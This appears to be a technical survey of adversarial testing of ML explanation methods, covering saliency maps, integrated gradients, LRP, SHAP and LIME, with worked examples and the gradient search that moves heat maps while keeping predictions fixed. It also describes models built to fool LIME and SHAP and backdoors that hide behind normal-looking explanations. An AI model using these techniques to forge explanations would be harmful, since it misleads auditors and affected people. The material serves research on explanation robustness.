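# Adversarial testing of AI explanations: finding inputs that make explanations unstable or misleading

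## Explanation methods and what it means for one to mislead

An explanation method takes a machine-learning model and one input and returns an account of what the model's output depended on. The account may be a heat map over an image, a ranking of the fields in a loan application, or a list of influential training examples. Developers use such accounts to debug models, and doctors or loan applicants may use them to check or contest a prediction. Adversarial testing of explanations searches for inputs, data or models for which the account is wrong while the prediction looks normal. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) surveys more than 50 papers on the subject and credits the first attack aimed at explanations to *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017).

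One of the cases in that paper is a photograph that a neural network correctly labels "trailer truck". Ghorbani and his co-authors changed the photograph by at most 8 units per pixel (pixel values usually run from 0 to 255), which is too little for a viewer to notice. The network still labelled the picture a trailer truck, but the heat maps from all three explanation methods they tried now centred on a cloud above the truck. Someone who saw only one of these new maps might conclude that the network recognises trucks by the sky. Whether that conclusion is false depends on what the heat map measures, so this section describes the methods first.

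### What the methods compute

Let $f(x)$ be the score that a model gives to the class it predicts, and let $x_1, \dots, x_d$ be the features of the input, such as pixels, words, or columns of a table. Most explanation methods produce an attribution, a list of numbers $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d$ with one entry per feature. A saliency map is an attribution for an image, displayed as a heat map. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) put most of the formulas below into a common notation and argue that every attribution method makes assumptions.

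The simplest attribution is the gradient, $\phi_i = \partial f / \partial x_i$, which measures how fast the score changes when feature $i$ alone changes by a tiny amount. Saliency maps often show its absolute value. The gradient can be near zero even for a feature that determined the prediction if the score has levelled off, a problem called saturation. Gradient times input, $\phi_i = x_i \, \partial f / \partial x_i$, multiplies the gradient by the feature's value. The product is the feature's exact contribution in a linear model and an approximation in any other model.

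Integrated gradients deals with saturation by comparing the input with a baseline $b$, a reference input such as an all-black image, and adding up the gradients along the straight line between the two:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - b_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(b + \alpha (x - b)\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

In practice, programs approximate the integral with a sum of 20 to 300 steps. The attributions add up to $f(x) - f(b)$, the whole difference in score, but how they divide it among the features depends on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey give the example $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point $(1, 1)$. With the baseline $(0, 0)$, each feature receives ½. With the baseline $(1, 0)$, the first feature receives 0 and the second receives 1, although the model and the prediction are the same.

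SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input, computes the gradient, and averages the result over many repetitions, typically 10 to 50. The average of the signed gradients approaches the gradient of a smoothed version of the model. Some versions average the absolute values instead, which does not give the gradient of any smoothed model.

Another group of methods sends a quantity backwards through the network from the output to the input. Ordinary backpropagation does this to compute the gradient. Guided backpropagation changes the pass at every ReLU (a unit that outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise) by setting negative gradient values to zero, so that what reaches the pixels is no longer the gradient of $f$. Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the score itself and shares it out layer by layer. In its basic rule, unit $i$ receives from the layer above

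$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj}} \, R_j$$

where $x_i$ is the unit's activation and $w_{ij}$ the weight of its connection to unit $j$. Each unit thus receives a share in proportion to what it contributed, and the total stays constant from layer to layer. DeepLIFT works with differences: it runs the network on a reference input as well, and passes credit back in proportion to how far each unit's activation moved away from its reference value. Its attributions add up to $f(x) - f(b)$, like those of integrated gradients.

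Grad-CAM applies only to convolutional networks, whose layers produce feature maps, coarse grids that record where in the image a pattern occurs. It weights each map $A^k$ in the last convolutional layer by $\alpha_k$, the gradient of the class score averaged over that map. It then adds the weighted maps, sets negative values to zero, and enlarges the result to the size of the image. Before enlargement, the result is $\text{ReLU}(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k)$.

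LIME and SHAP need no access to the inside of the model. LIME creates many altered copies of the input, asks the model for its prediction on each, and fits a simple linear model to the answers, with more weight on the copies closest to the original. The coefficients of the linear model are the attribution. SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Let $v(S)$ be the model's average output when the features in a set $S$ keep their values and the others take values from a reference dataset. The attribution of feature $i$ is

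$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|! \, (d - |S| - 1)!}{d!} \, \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big]$$

In words, a feature's Shapley value is the average change in output when that feature is added, taken over all orders in which the features can be added. An exact calculation needs $2^d$ values of $v$, which is generally impractical above about 20 features, so most software estimates the sum from samples. Both LIME and SHAP query the model on recombined records, and some of these are off-manifold inputs, such as a 19-year-old applicant with 30 years of employment. The model's training data contained no such record, but its output for that record still affects the explanation.

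Influence functions score training examples instead of features. For a training example $z_i$ and a test example $z_t$, the influence is

$$I(z_i, z_t) = -\nabla_\theta L(z_t)^\top H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta L(z_i)$$

where $L$ is the model's loss (its error on an example), $\theta$ stands for its weights, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The number estimates how the error on the test example would change if training gave slightly more weight to $z_i$. Ghorbani and his co-authors attacked this method too. For a photograph of a sunflower, the three most influential training images were sunflowers and yellow petals. After an invisible change to the photograph they were pink and red roses, and the network had become more confident that it was looking at a sunflower.

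*When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2021) also discusses other forms of explanation, including comparisons with typical examples of a class, if-then rules, and counterfactuals such as "the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been higher". Most attacks have targeted attributions.

### Instability and unfaithfulness

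The truck photograph shows instability, in which two nearly identical inputs with nearly identical outputs receive very different explanations. An explanation is unfaithful if it does not reflect what the model relied on, and either fault can occur without the other.

Consider a loan model that looks at income and postcode, and suppose that its score depends on the postcode alone. Now take an explanation method that ignores the model and returns the attribution $(1, 0)$, all credit to income, for every applicant. One formal definition of stability, which Sarpong and Commey list among their axioms, requires a constant $L$ such that

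$$\|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\| \le L \, \|x - x'\|$$

for any two inputs. The constant explanation meets this with $L = 0$, the best value possible. No attack on the input can move it, and it is wrong about every applicant. The case is less artificial than it looks, because guided backpropagation comes uncomfortably close to it: Sarpong and Commey cite experiments in which its maps for standard image classifiers stayed visually similar after the network's weights had given way to random numbers.

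Conversely, an explanation can reverse after a small change in the input and still be correct. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$, and use the gradient as the explanation. The gradient is $(1, 0)$ at $(1.01, 1.00)$ and $(0, 1)$ at $(1.00, 1.01)$, while the score is 1.01 at both points. Both gradients are correct because a tiny change to the larger input changes the score and a tiny change to the smaller one does not.

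Ghorbani and colleagues say much the same about their own attack. A saliency map correctly measures the network's sensitivity at one exact input, whether that is the original photograph or the altered one. They attribute the fragility to the network. This is a fair defence of the gradient as a measurement, but it is little help to a doctor who wants to know which part of a scan to examine. She cannot act on a map that holds for one image and fails for another that looks the same to her. The error in the truck case is to infer "this is why the network sees a truck" from "the score is most sensitive here", and readers of heat maps routinely make that inference.

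Disagreement between explanation methods does not by itself show that any of them is at fault. In the example of $x_1 x_2$, two attributions differ and both are right, because they are measured against different baselines. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of those explanations may well have been unfaithful, but one can judge that only after specifying what each attribution is supposed to measure.

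An explanation can agree with human judgement without being faithful to the model. Vadillo and colleagues distinguish the model's explanation from the one a human expert would give for the same case. For example, a heat map that highlights a truck in an image looks right to a person whether or not the network used the truck in its prediction.

A tester can measure stability by comparing explanations with one another, without knowing what drove the model's output. Measuring faithfulness requires some independent knowledge of what drove it, which is much harder to get. Most attacks in the literature therefore test stability. Passing them does not show that a method is faithful, because a method that gives the same explanation for every input would also pass.

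### The parts of a test

To describe a test fully, one has to specify the model, the explanation method, what the tester may change, what must stay fixed, and how to measure the difference between the two explanations. Writing $g(f, x)$ for the explanation of model $f$ at input $x$, the search by Ghorbani and colleagues looks like this:

$$\max_{\delta} \; D\big( g(f, x), \, g(f, x + \delta) \big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \;\; \text{same predicted label}$$

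Here $\delta$ is the change to the image and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel. The limit $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. $D$ measures how much the explanation has changed. Top-k intersection, one common choice, is the share of the $k$ highest-scored features that two attributions have in common. Rank correlation measures how similarly two attributions order all the features, on a scale from -1 to 1. Neither measure accounts for where the features lie in the image.

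That search is untargeted in its general form, because any large change to the explanation counts as success. A targeted attack aims at an explanation chosen in advance. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, altered a photograph of a dog so that its heat map resembled that of a cat, and made another photograph's heat map spell out the words "this explanation was manipulated". They required all the network's outputs to stay approximately constant, whereas Ghorbani and colleagues required only that the top label stay the same. The stricter requirement makes the demonstration more convincing, because a shift in the outputs could itself be a legitimate reason for a different explanation.

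The limits on the change also vary. *SoK*, Noppel and Wressnegger's systematic review of attacks and defences, lists tests where the change must be imperceptible, where the same change must work on many inputs, and where the attacker controls only a patch of the image.

When the attacker changes the model instead of the input, "the prediction stays the same" needs a separate definition. Noppel and Wressnegger define it either as the altered model having about the same accuracy as the original or as the two models agreeing on nearly every input. The second definition is much stricter. Two models that are each 90% accurate can disagree on up to 20% of inputs if they never make errors on the same input, and nobody should expect the same explanations from models that differ that much.

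### What an attacker can change

Baniecki and Biecek sort attacks by whether they change the data, the model, both, or the explanation itself. Their "data" category covers the input being explained and the reference data that a method such as SHAP uses to compute its averages. Separating the two is useful because different people control them. In the table, $x'$, $X'$, $f'$ and $g'$ are the altered versions of the input, the reference data, the model and the explanation.

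| What changes | What stays about the same | What the attack achieves |
|---|---|---|
| The input, $x \to x'$ | The prediction: $f(x) \approx f(x')$ | A different explanation for a similar input |
| The reference data, $X \to X'$ | The model | A different account of which features matter |
| The model, $f \to f'$ | Predictions on real inputs: $f(x) \approx f'(x)$ | A different explanation for the same input |
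| Model and input together (a backdoor) | Depends on the variant: the prediction or the explanation | A hidden trigger in the input switches the deception on |
| The explanation, $g \to g'$ | Its fit to the model's predictions | A more reassuring account of the same model |

Backdoors fit the usual definition of an explanation attack only loosely. In one variant that Baniecki and Biecek describe, the trigger changes the prediction but leaves the explanation looking the same, so the explanation hides an attack on the output. The method in the last row changes neither the model nor the data. If features are correlated, someone can write several sets of rules that all match a model's predictions well and pick the one that leaves out race and gender.

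The evidence is uneven across these rows. Of the 11 studies in the survey that attack explanations of image classifiers, 8 use ImageNet, a collection of photographs. Work on tabular data uses a wider range of datasets, and there was little work on language models at the time of the survey.

### Who might cause a misleading explanation

An explanation can change a lot by some measure without misleading anyone. Ghorbani and colleagues compared their attacks with random noise that moved every pixel up or down by 8 units. Under this noise, on average less than 30% of the 1,000 most salient pixels stayed in the top 1,000, for all three explanation methods. But the overall shape of the heat maps changed little, so a person might have read the noisy maps in much the same way.

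An outsider who controls the input could make an explanation misleading on purpose. Ghorbani and colleagues imagine an attacker who alters a pathology image to move the heat map and so misdirect a biopsy. The motive is a little hard to see, since an attacker who can alter the image could target the diagnosis instead. Noppel and Wressnegger suggest a better motive. Security teams hope to use explanations to detect attacks on predictions, so an attacker who has changed the prediction has good reason to forge the explanation as well. Vadillo and colleagues add that a suitable explanation could persuade an expert to accept a wrong classification.

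The model's owner has the most power to mislead and often the clearest motive. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) separates cooperative settings from adversarial ones. In a cooperative setting, such as debugging a model or building a skin cancer detection tool with the doctors who will use it, everyone wants the most informative explanation available. In an adversarial setting, the parties' interests conflict. The paper's standard example is a bank that refuses a loan. The bank built the system and provides the explanation. The applicant, or an outside examiner acting for her, wants to know whether the refusal was discriminatory. The bank knows that she may use the explanation to challenge the decision, so it has no incentive to give real insight into the system.

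Techniques for acting on that incentive exist. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built a model that discriminates on real records but not on the artificial ones that LIME and SHAP generate. The incentive and the technique do not show that any bank has done this, but the argument by Bordt and co-authors does not depend on it. They argue that the owner has no need to attack anything, because explanations of single decisions are ambiguous enough for the owner to choose a convenient one.

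The product $x_1 x_2$ shows how easy this is. If the bank wants to avoid discussing the first feature, it can choose the baseline $(1, 0)$ and correctly report that the second feature accounts for the entire score. The bank has not changed the input, dataset or model, so a search for manipulation would find nothing. Sarpong and Commey would have the bank report its baseline along with the attribution, so that an examiner can at least recompute the attribution with a different baseline. Bordt and colleagues doubt that this kind of checking is very useful, because they think an examiner can usually learn more by testing the system's decisions directly.

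## How gradient-based attribution fails on ordinary inputs

An attribution can mislead even when nobody has tampered with anything or has a motive to mislead. Gradient-based methods have several such failures, most of which are simple enough to reproduce by hand on a function of one or two features.

### Saturation

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients partly to deal with saturation. Their example is a network with a single input and a single ReLU:

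$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is therefore 0, and so is gradient times input. Both methods give the model's only feature no credit, although lowering $x$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients with baseline $b = 0$ averages the gradient between 0 and 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half of that interval and 0 over the second, so the average is ½. Multiplying by $x - b = 2$ gives an attribution of 1.

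Guided backpropagation also gives 0 here, because it passes a signal back through a ReLU only if that ReLU is on for the given input, and at $x = 2$ this one is off. LIME may also give 0. If all its altered copies of the input lie between 1.5 and 2.5, for example, the model returns 1 for each and the fitted line is flat.

Real classifiers saturate in much the same way. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) gradually brightened a photograph from black and recorded the score that Inception V4, an image classifier, gave to the correct class. The score rose early, then levelled off and hardly changed near full brightness. A gradient taken at the full-brightness photograph is measured on this plateau, so it cannot show a user what raised the score earlier.

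### The choice of baseline

Integrated gradients avoids saturation, but it needs a baseline. Each attribution contains the factor $x_i - b_i$, so a feature whose value equals its baseline gets exactly 0. With the usual black baseline, black pixels get no credit, however much they contributed to the prediction. Sturmfels and colleagues show a heat map for "killer whale" that leaves out the black parts of the whale. They also imagine a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's reading were 0, integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline would attribute none of the predicted risk to blood sugar, although such a reading would be fatal.

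Sundararajan and colleagues think that some baseline is unavoidable. When people blame an outcome on a cause, they compare it with what would have happened without the cause, and the baseline represents that absence. They advise choosing a baseline that the network scores near zero and that contains no signal. A near-zero score is not enough, because a picture of a microscope with a tiny adversarial change might score zero for "elephant", but attributions measured against it would partly reflect that picture. For images, they suggest black or random noise. For text, they suggest replacing each word's numerical representation with a vector of zeros, although no real word has that representation.

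Sturmfels and colleagues tried five alternatives to a black baseline. One was the valid image farthest from the original. It differs from the original at every pixel, but it contains so much information about the original that it hardly represents absence. A blurred copy gives more importance to pixels that differ from their neighbours. Random noise, either uniform or centred on the original pixel values, comes close to some pixels by chance, so one has to average over many draws. The fifth alternative, expected gradients, averages over images from the training set. It replaces a missing pixel with values that occur in real data, but *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that it often overestimates the importance of irrelevant background.

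One comparison of baselines used 1,000 correctly classified images, removing the highest-scored pixels first and tracking how fast the class score fell. Training images and uniform noise did better than most baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them, which suggests that the test may favour a baseline that represents missing pixels the same way the test does. Another test removed a box around the centre of mass of each heat map. All the baselines performed about equally, and only slightly better than a random map, perhaps because the object in a photograph is usually near the middle.

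A more basic problem with these tests is that an image with pixels removed is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because the image is strange and not because the pixels were important. Sturmfels and colleagues end without recommending a baseline. According to *GANMEX*, a paper on baseline choice, most methods use a single uniform value by default, and the choice is an afterthought.

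Attribution methods can disagree even when they use the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 3)$. Along the straight line between the two points, $x_1$ is always the smaller value, so integrated gradients gives it the full credit of 1. The Shapley value switches features from baseline to input one at a time. The output stays at 0 until both features have switched, regardless of their order, so each receives ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

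### Constant shifts in the data

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, found a way to change an attribution without changing what the model does. Add a constant vector $m$ to every input, and subtract $w \cdot m$ from the bias $c$ of each unit in the first layer, where $w$ is that unit's weights. The two changes cancel:

$$w \cdot (x + m) + (c - w \cdot m) = w \cdot x + c$$

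The second network thus gives the same output and gradients for $x + m$ as the first gives for $x$.

A linear model with weights $w = (2, 1)$ and no bias gives the input $x = (1, 1)$ a score of 3. Gradient times input is $(2, 1)$, so the first feature appears more important. Shifting the data by $m = (0, 3)$ changes the input to $(1, 4)$, and changing the bias to $-3$ keeps the score at $2 + 4 - 3 = 3$. Gradient times input is now $(2, 4)$, so the second feature appears more important. Ordinary data preparation involves such shifts. For example, converting a temperature column from Celsius to kelvin adds 273.15 to every entry.

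The experiments used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units that classified 98.3% of the digits correctly. The first test subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that values ranged from -1 to 0 instead of 0 to 1. In later tests, $m$ was a picture, either a pattern of checkered boxes or a hand-drawn cat. The table includes PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which use the covariance of the data, and a constant shift does not change that covariance.

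| Method | Same shift for every pixel | Shift in the form of a picture |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, guided backpropagation, PatternNet | Same map | Same map |
| PatternAttribution | Same map | Same map |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | Same map | Different map |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | Different map | Different map |
| Gradient times input | Different map | Different map |
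| LRP | Different map | Different map |

SmoothGrad behaves like the method it averages. Integrated gradients with a black baseline passed the first test because Kindermans and colleagues defined black as the lowest pixel value in the shifted data, so the baseline shifted with the images. When the shift is a picture, different pixels change by different amounts, which a uniformly black baseline cannot match.

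To produce the cat, they solved for the shift that would make gradient times input equal the drawing for one chosen digit. They then limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible. A cat was visible in the heat maps for a handwritten digit under gradient times input, LRP, and integrated gradients with either baseline.

A good reply is that an attribution is always relative to a baseline. In the small example, integrated gradients with baseline $(0, 0)$ gives $(2, 4)$ for the shifted input. The old zero point is $(0, 3)$ in the new coordinates, and using it as the baseline gives the original attribution, $(2, 1)$. For any network and any shift $m$, including the one in the cat example, integrated gradients does not change if $m$ is added to both the baseline and the input. On this view, which Sarpong and Commey share, both attributions are correct, just as with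 their two baselines for $x_1 x_2$.

The reply works well for integrated gradients, where the user has to name a baseline, but less well for gradient times input and basic LRP, which have no such setting. Whoever chose the pixel scale or the unit of temperature also chose the zero point, probably for numerical convenience, and a reader of the heat map cannot see that choice. Kindermans and colleagues note that normalising the data before attribution can undo a constant shift, but not every transformation that leaves the predictions unchanged. They also point out that a person would notice a cat in the explanation of a digit, but might miss a similar distortion in an audio or language model.

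### Modified backpropagation

Guided backpropagation passed the shift tests but has a more serious fault. Its maps are much cleaner than plain gradient maps, and Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) argue in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that this is because they partly copy the input image.

The argument starts with a small convolutional network with random weights. Each filter is a vector $w$, and it responds to a small image patch $y$ if $w \cdot y > 0$. For each patch, the backward pass adds up the filters that responded, each multiplied by a weight from the layer above. In an ordinary gradient, about half of those weights are negative, and the sum is noise. Guided backpropagation sets the negative weights to zero, which leaves a positively weighted average of the filters that responded, all of which point partly in the patch's direction.

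Suppose a patch is $(1, 0)$ and the network has many filters of each of the four types $(1, 1)$, $(1, -1)$, $(-1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$. Only the first two types respond. If their weights are positive and have about the same total for each type, the weighted filters add up to roughly a multiple of the patch. Repeating this for every patch reassembles the image, whichever class the map is supposed to explain.

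The number of filters needed is realistic. Nie and colleagues calculate that for 3-by-3 filters on a colour image, around 1,000 are enough to bring the error below 0.1. Small patches are essential. A random network in which every hidden unit was connected to the whole image produced a worse copy with 70,000 hidden units than a convolutional network did with 64 filters.

In a trained network, the map is an incomplete copy of the image. Filters in the first layer mostly respond to edges and later layers respond to more specific patterns, so patches that contain neither are filtered out. The claim that the image is filtered the same way for every class is less rigorous than the result for random weights. It relies on the observation that units in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, have very similar weight distributions, which the paper illustrates with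 only two units.

The experiments do support it, however. For 10,000 ImageNet images, the researchers measured the distance between the maps for two randomly chosen classes. The distance was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation. They also altered a picture of a panda slightly so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the guided backpropagation map hardly changed. The same mechanism explains why guided backpropagation gives similar maps for trained and random networks.

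Several versions of LRP lose information for a different reason, as Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, showed. These versions use the $z^+$ rule, which counts only positive contributions when it passes relevance from one layer to the one below. Each layer then multiplies the relevance scores by a matrix with no negative entries. Suppose that every layer uses the matrix

$$A = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

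An explanation of the first class starts from $(1, 0)$ and an explanation of the second from $(0, 1)$. After one layer, the vectors are about $(0.67, 0.33)$ and $(0.33, 0.67)$. After five layers, they are $(0.502, 0.498)$ and $(0.498, 0.502)$, so the two maps are practically identical.

Sixt and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1. Such a matrix turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. Software rescales a heat map before displaying it, so the size of the multiple does not matter, although its sign may. The backward pass starts with the network's last layers, which decide between the classes, so the influence of these layers goes through the most multiplications and can fade the most.

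On VGG-16, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on one photograph looked the same. The L1 difference between them was 0.000371 after both were scaled to the range from 0 to 1. In tests on 200 images with VGG-16 and ResNet-50, every modified backpropagation method tested except DeepLIFT showed the same kind of convergence. The theorem does not apply to guided backpropagation, because the extra ReLU makes the backward pass non-linear, so the relevant account is the one by Nie and colleagues. Some versions of LRP also subtract negative contributions, but they still converged at the most common settings. More extreme settings avoided this but produced rather noisy maps.

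DeepLIFT avoids this convergence because positive and negative relevance affect each other at every layer. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too. The basic LRP rule also avoids convergence, but in a network with only linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling, it is equivalent to gradient times input, so it has the same problems with saturation and shifted data.

DeepLIFT has another weakness, which it shares with LRP: its attributions can depend on how someone wrote the network. Sundararajan and colleagues compare these two:

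$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The outputs of $f$ and $g$ are equal for every input. At $(3, 1)$, with $(0, 0)$ as the reference, DeepLIFT gives $(1.5, -0.5)$ for $f$ and $(2, -1)$ for $g$. Integrated gradients gives $(1.5, -0.5)$ for both, because it uses only the function's gradients, which do not depend on how the network computes the function.

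Despite these faults, modified backpropagation methods often do well on tests that cover up the highlighted pixels and measure how far the prediction falls. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) tries to explain both the faults and the good test results. It proposes that these methods produce maps that align with the input. This explanation covers guided backpropagation as well as LRP and does not require non-negative matrices. If a photograph contains one large object, for example, a map that picks out the object's edges can do well on these tests because it marks pixels that the network needs, even if the map would be the same for any other class.

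### An impossibility theorem for integrated gradients and SHAP

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that two popular mathematical properties, completeness and linearity, do not help attribution methods answer some common questions. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear.

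The difficulty appears even with one feature. For the input $x = 1$ and the baseline 0, completeness requires the attribution to be $f(1) - f(0)$.

| Model | $f(0)$ | $f(1)$ | Attribution | Effect of raising $x$ slightly from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| $\min(2x, \, 2 - x)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |
| $\lvert x - ½ \rvert + ½$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | Output rises |

If $f$ is a loan score, an applicant who learns that her feature has an attribution of 1 cannot tell whether to raise or lower the feature. A feature with an attribution of 0 can still affect the score, because the first and third models are identical for every $x$ above ½.

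The theorem extends this to models with many features, under two assumptions. First, the baseline must give some weight to values of the feature outside the neighbourhood of the input being explained. This is nearly always true, because a single training record outside the neighbourhood is enough for SHAP, and a black baseline image is far from most photographs. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour in question near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

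Now let a user look at the attributions and decide between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near the input, for example that the output rises with the feature or that it falls. Let $p_A$ be the user's lowest probability of a correct answer over all models for which the first hypothesis is true, and $p_B$ the lowest over all models for which the second is true. For any complete and linear method and any decision rule,

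$$p_A + p_B \le 1$$

A coin flip achieves ½ + ½ = 1 without any attribution. The proof constructs one model of each kind, both with the same attribution for the feature, similar to the first two rows of the table. Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to recourse, where a person wants to know which way to change a feature, and to spurious features, where a developer wants to know whether the model responds to something like a watermark on an X-ray.

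The theorem is about what a user can infer from attribution methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, as integrated gradients and SHAP do. Sarpong and Commey summarise it slightly inaccurately, as a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

$p_A$ and $p_B$ are worst cases over every model in a very large class, so the networks that people actually train may be better behaved. One response in the paper is an average-case result for the simple models $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. At $x = 1$, for a suitable range of baselines, the attribution has the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time. However, people are unlikely to deploy models like these.

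One experiment used eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For each dataset, the researchers trained ten networks and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range to measure how the output responded. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing on almost every task. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but all the methods were near chance on images. Each image feature was a single pixel, whereas people usually read heat maps by region, so the image result is less damaging than it sounds.

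The baseline mattered here too. Integrated gradients generally worked better with every feature set to its minimum than to its average, and Bilodeau and colleagues see no way to know this in advance without detailed knowledge of the data and the model. They also describe a practical case in which the mistaken inference could do harm. In a study of cancer trials, Liu and co-authors concluded from near-zero Shapley values that some eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival measure. The theorem shows that the values alone could not support this conclusion, though it does not show that the conclusion was false.

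If the model is linear, all the usual methods still recover its behaviour exactly. For any model, the gradient shows exactly whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change in one feature, while methods that satisfy completeness and linearity can still fail at this. However, this same gradient gave 0 in the saturation example, and it is reliable only for small changes.

For larger changes, one can query the model directly. Suppose that the output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in the input, and that a developer wants to know whether some increase of up to $\delta$ in a feature would move the output by at least $\epsilon$. She tries $n$ random values in that range and reports a dependence only if she sees one. This test never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real dependence with probability at least

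$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\epsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, five queries give a detection rate of 92%. With $L = 100$, the same formula requires about 575 queries for a rate of 90%, and for most deep networks nobody knows a tight value of $L$. The number of queries also grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten pixels of a watermark require roughly 20,000 queries with $L = 1$. That is practical for checking one suspected watermark, but not for searching every group of pixels in a photograph.

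## Searching for small image changes that alter the explanation

The failures above occur on ordinary inputs, but finding an image like the altered truck photograph takes a deliberate search. Ghorbani and colleagues published the basic form of this search, and most later attacks change either its goal or the model access it requires.

### The basic search

The task is to alter the explanation as much as possible without moving any pixel by more than $\epsilon$ and without changing the predicted label. Top-k intersection and rank correlation can measure the result, but they cannot steer the search. Both depend only on the order of the pixels, so a tiny change to the image usually leaves them exactly where they were and gives no direction to move in. Ghorbani and colleagues steer by quantities that vary smoothly. They divide each map by its total, so that only the relative scores $\phi_i$ count,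 and then increase one of these:

| Attack | Quantity $D(x')$ to increase | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | $-\sum_{i \in B} \phi_i(x')$ | Take score away from $B$, the $k$ pixels that scored highest in the original map |
| Centre of mass | $\lVert C(x') - C(x) \rVert_2$ | Move the map's centre of mass $C$ as far as possible |
| Target region | $\sum_{i \in A} \phi_i(x')$ | Gather score in a region $A$ that the tester chose |

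The target-region attack moved the truck's heat maps to the cloud. Ghorbani and colleagues marked out the cloud with a program that divides a picture into patches of similar pixels.

All three attacks use the same update. Starting from the original image, each step computes how $D$ would respond to a small change in every pixel, and moves every pixel by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction that increases $D$:

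$$x^{(p)} = x^{(p-1)} + \alpha \, \text{sign}\big( \nabla D(x^{(p-1)}) \big)$$

If a pixel has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original value, the program sets it back to the limit. After the last step, it discards every image it has produced whose label differs from the original image's, and returns the remaining image with the largest $D$. The program uses the label only in this final choice.

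The experiments used $\alpha = 0.5$ and 300 steps. A pixel can reach the limit of 8 in 16 steps, so most of the steps rearrange changes within that limit.

### Why the search stalls on ReLU networks

This procedure fails at the first step on most image classifiers. A ReLU network divides the space of images into regions, and within each region its score is a linear function of the pixels. A plain gradient map is therefore constant inside a region and jumps at the border. The update depends on the map's rate of change, a second derivative of the score, which is zero inside each region.

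The function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ from the first section equals $x_2 + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. At $(1.01, 1.00)$ its gradient map is $(1, 0)$, and it stays $(1, 0)$ for every small change that keeps $x_1$ larger than $x_2$. A gradient-based search can't find a way to lower the first feature's score there, because the gradient of that score is zero.

Now replace the ReLU with softplus, a smooth curve of nearly the same shape:

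$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big)$$

With $\beta = 100$, the first feature's score becomes $1 / (1 + e^{-100(x_1 - x_2)})$, which is about 0.73 at the starting point. The score falls if $x_1$ decreases or $x_2$ increases, so the search now has a direction. Two steps of size 0.005 lead to $(1.00, 1.01)$, where the gradient map of the original function has reversed to $(0, 1)$ and the output is still 1.01.

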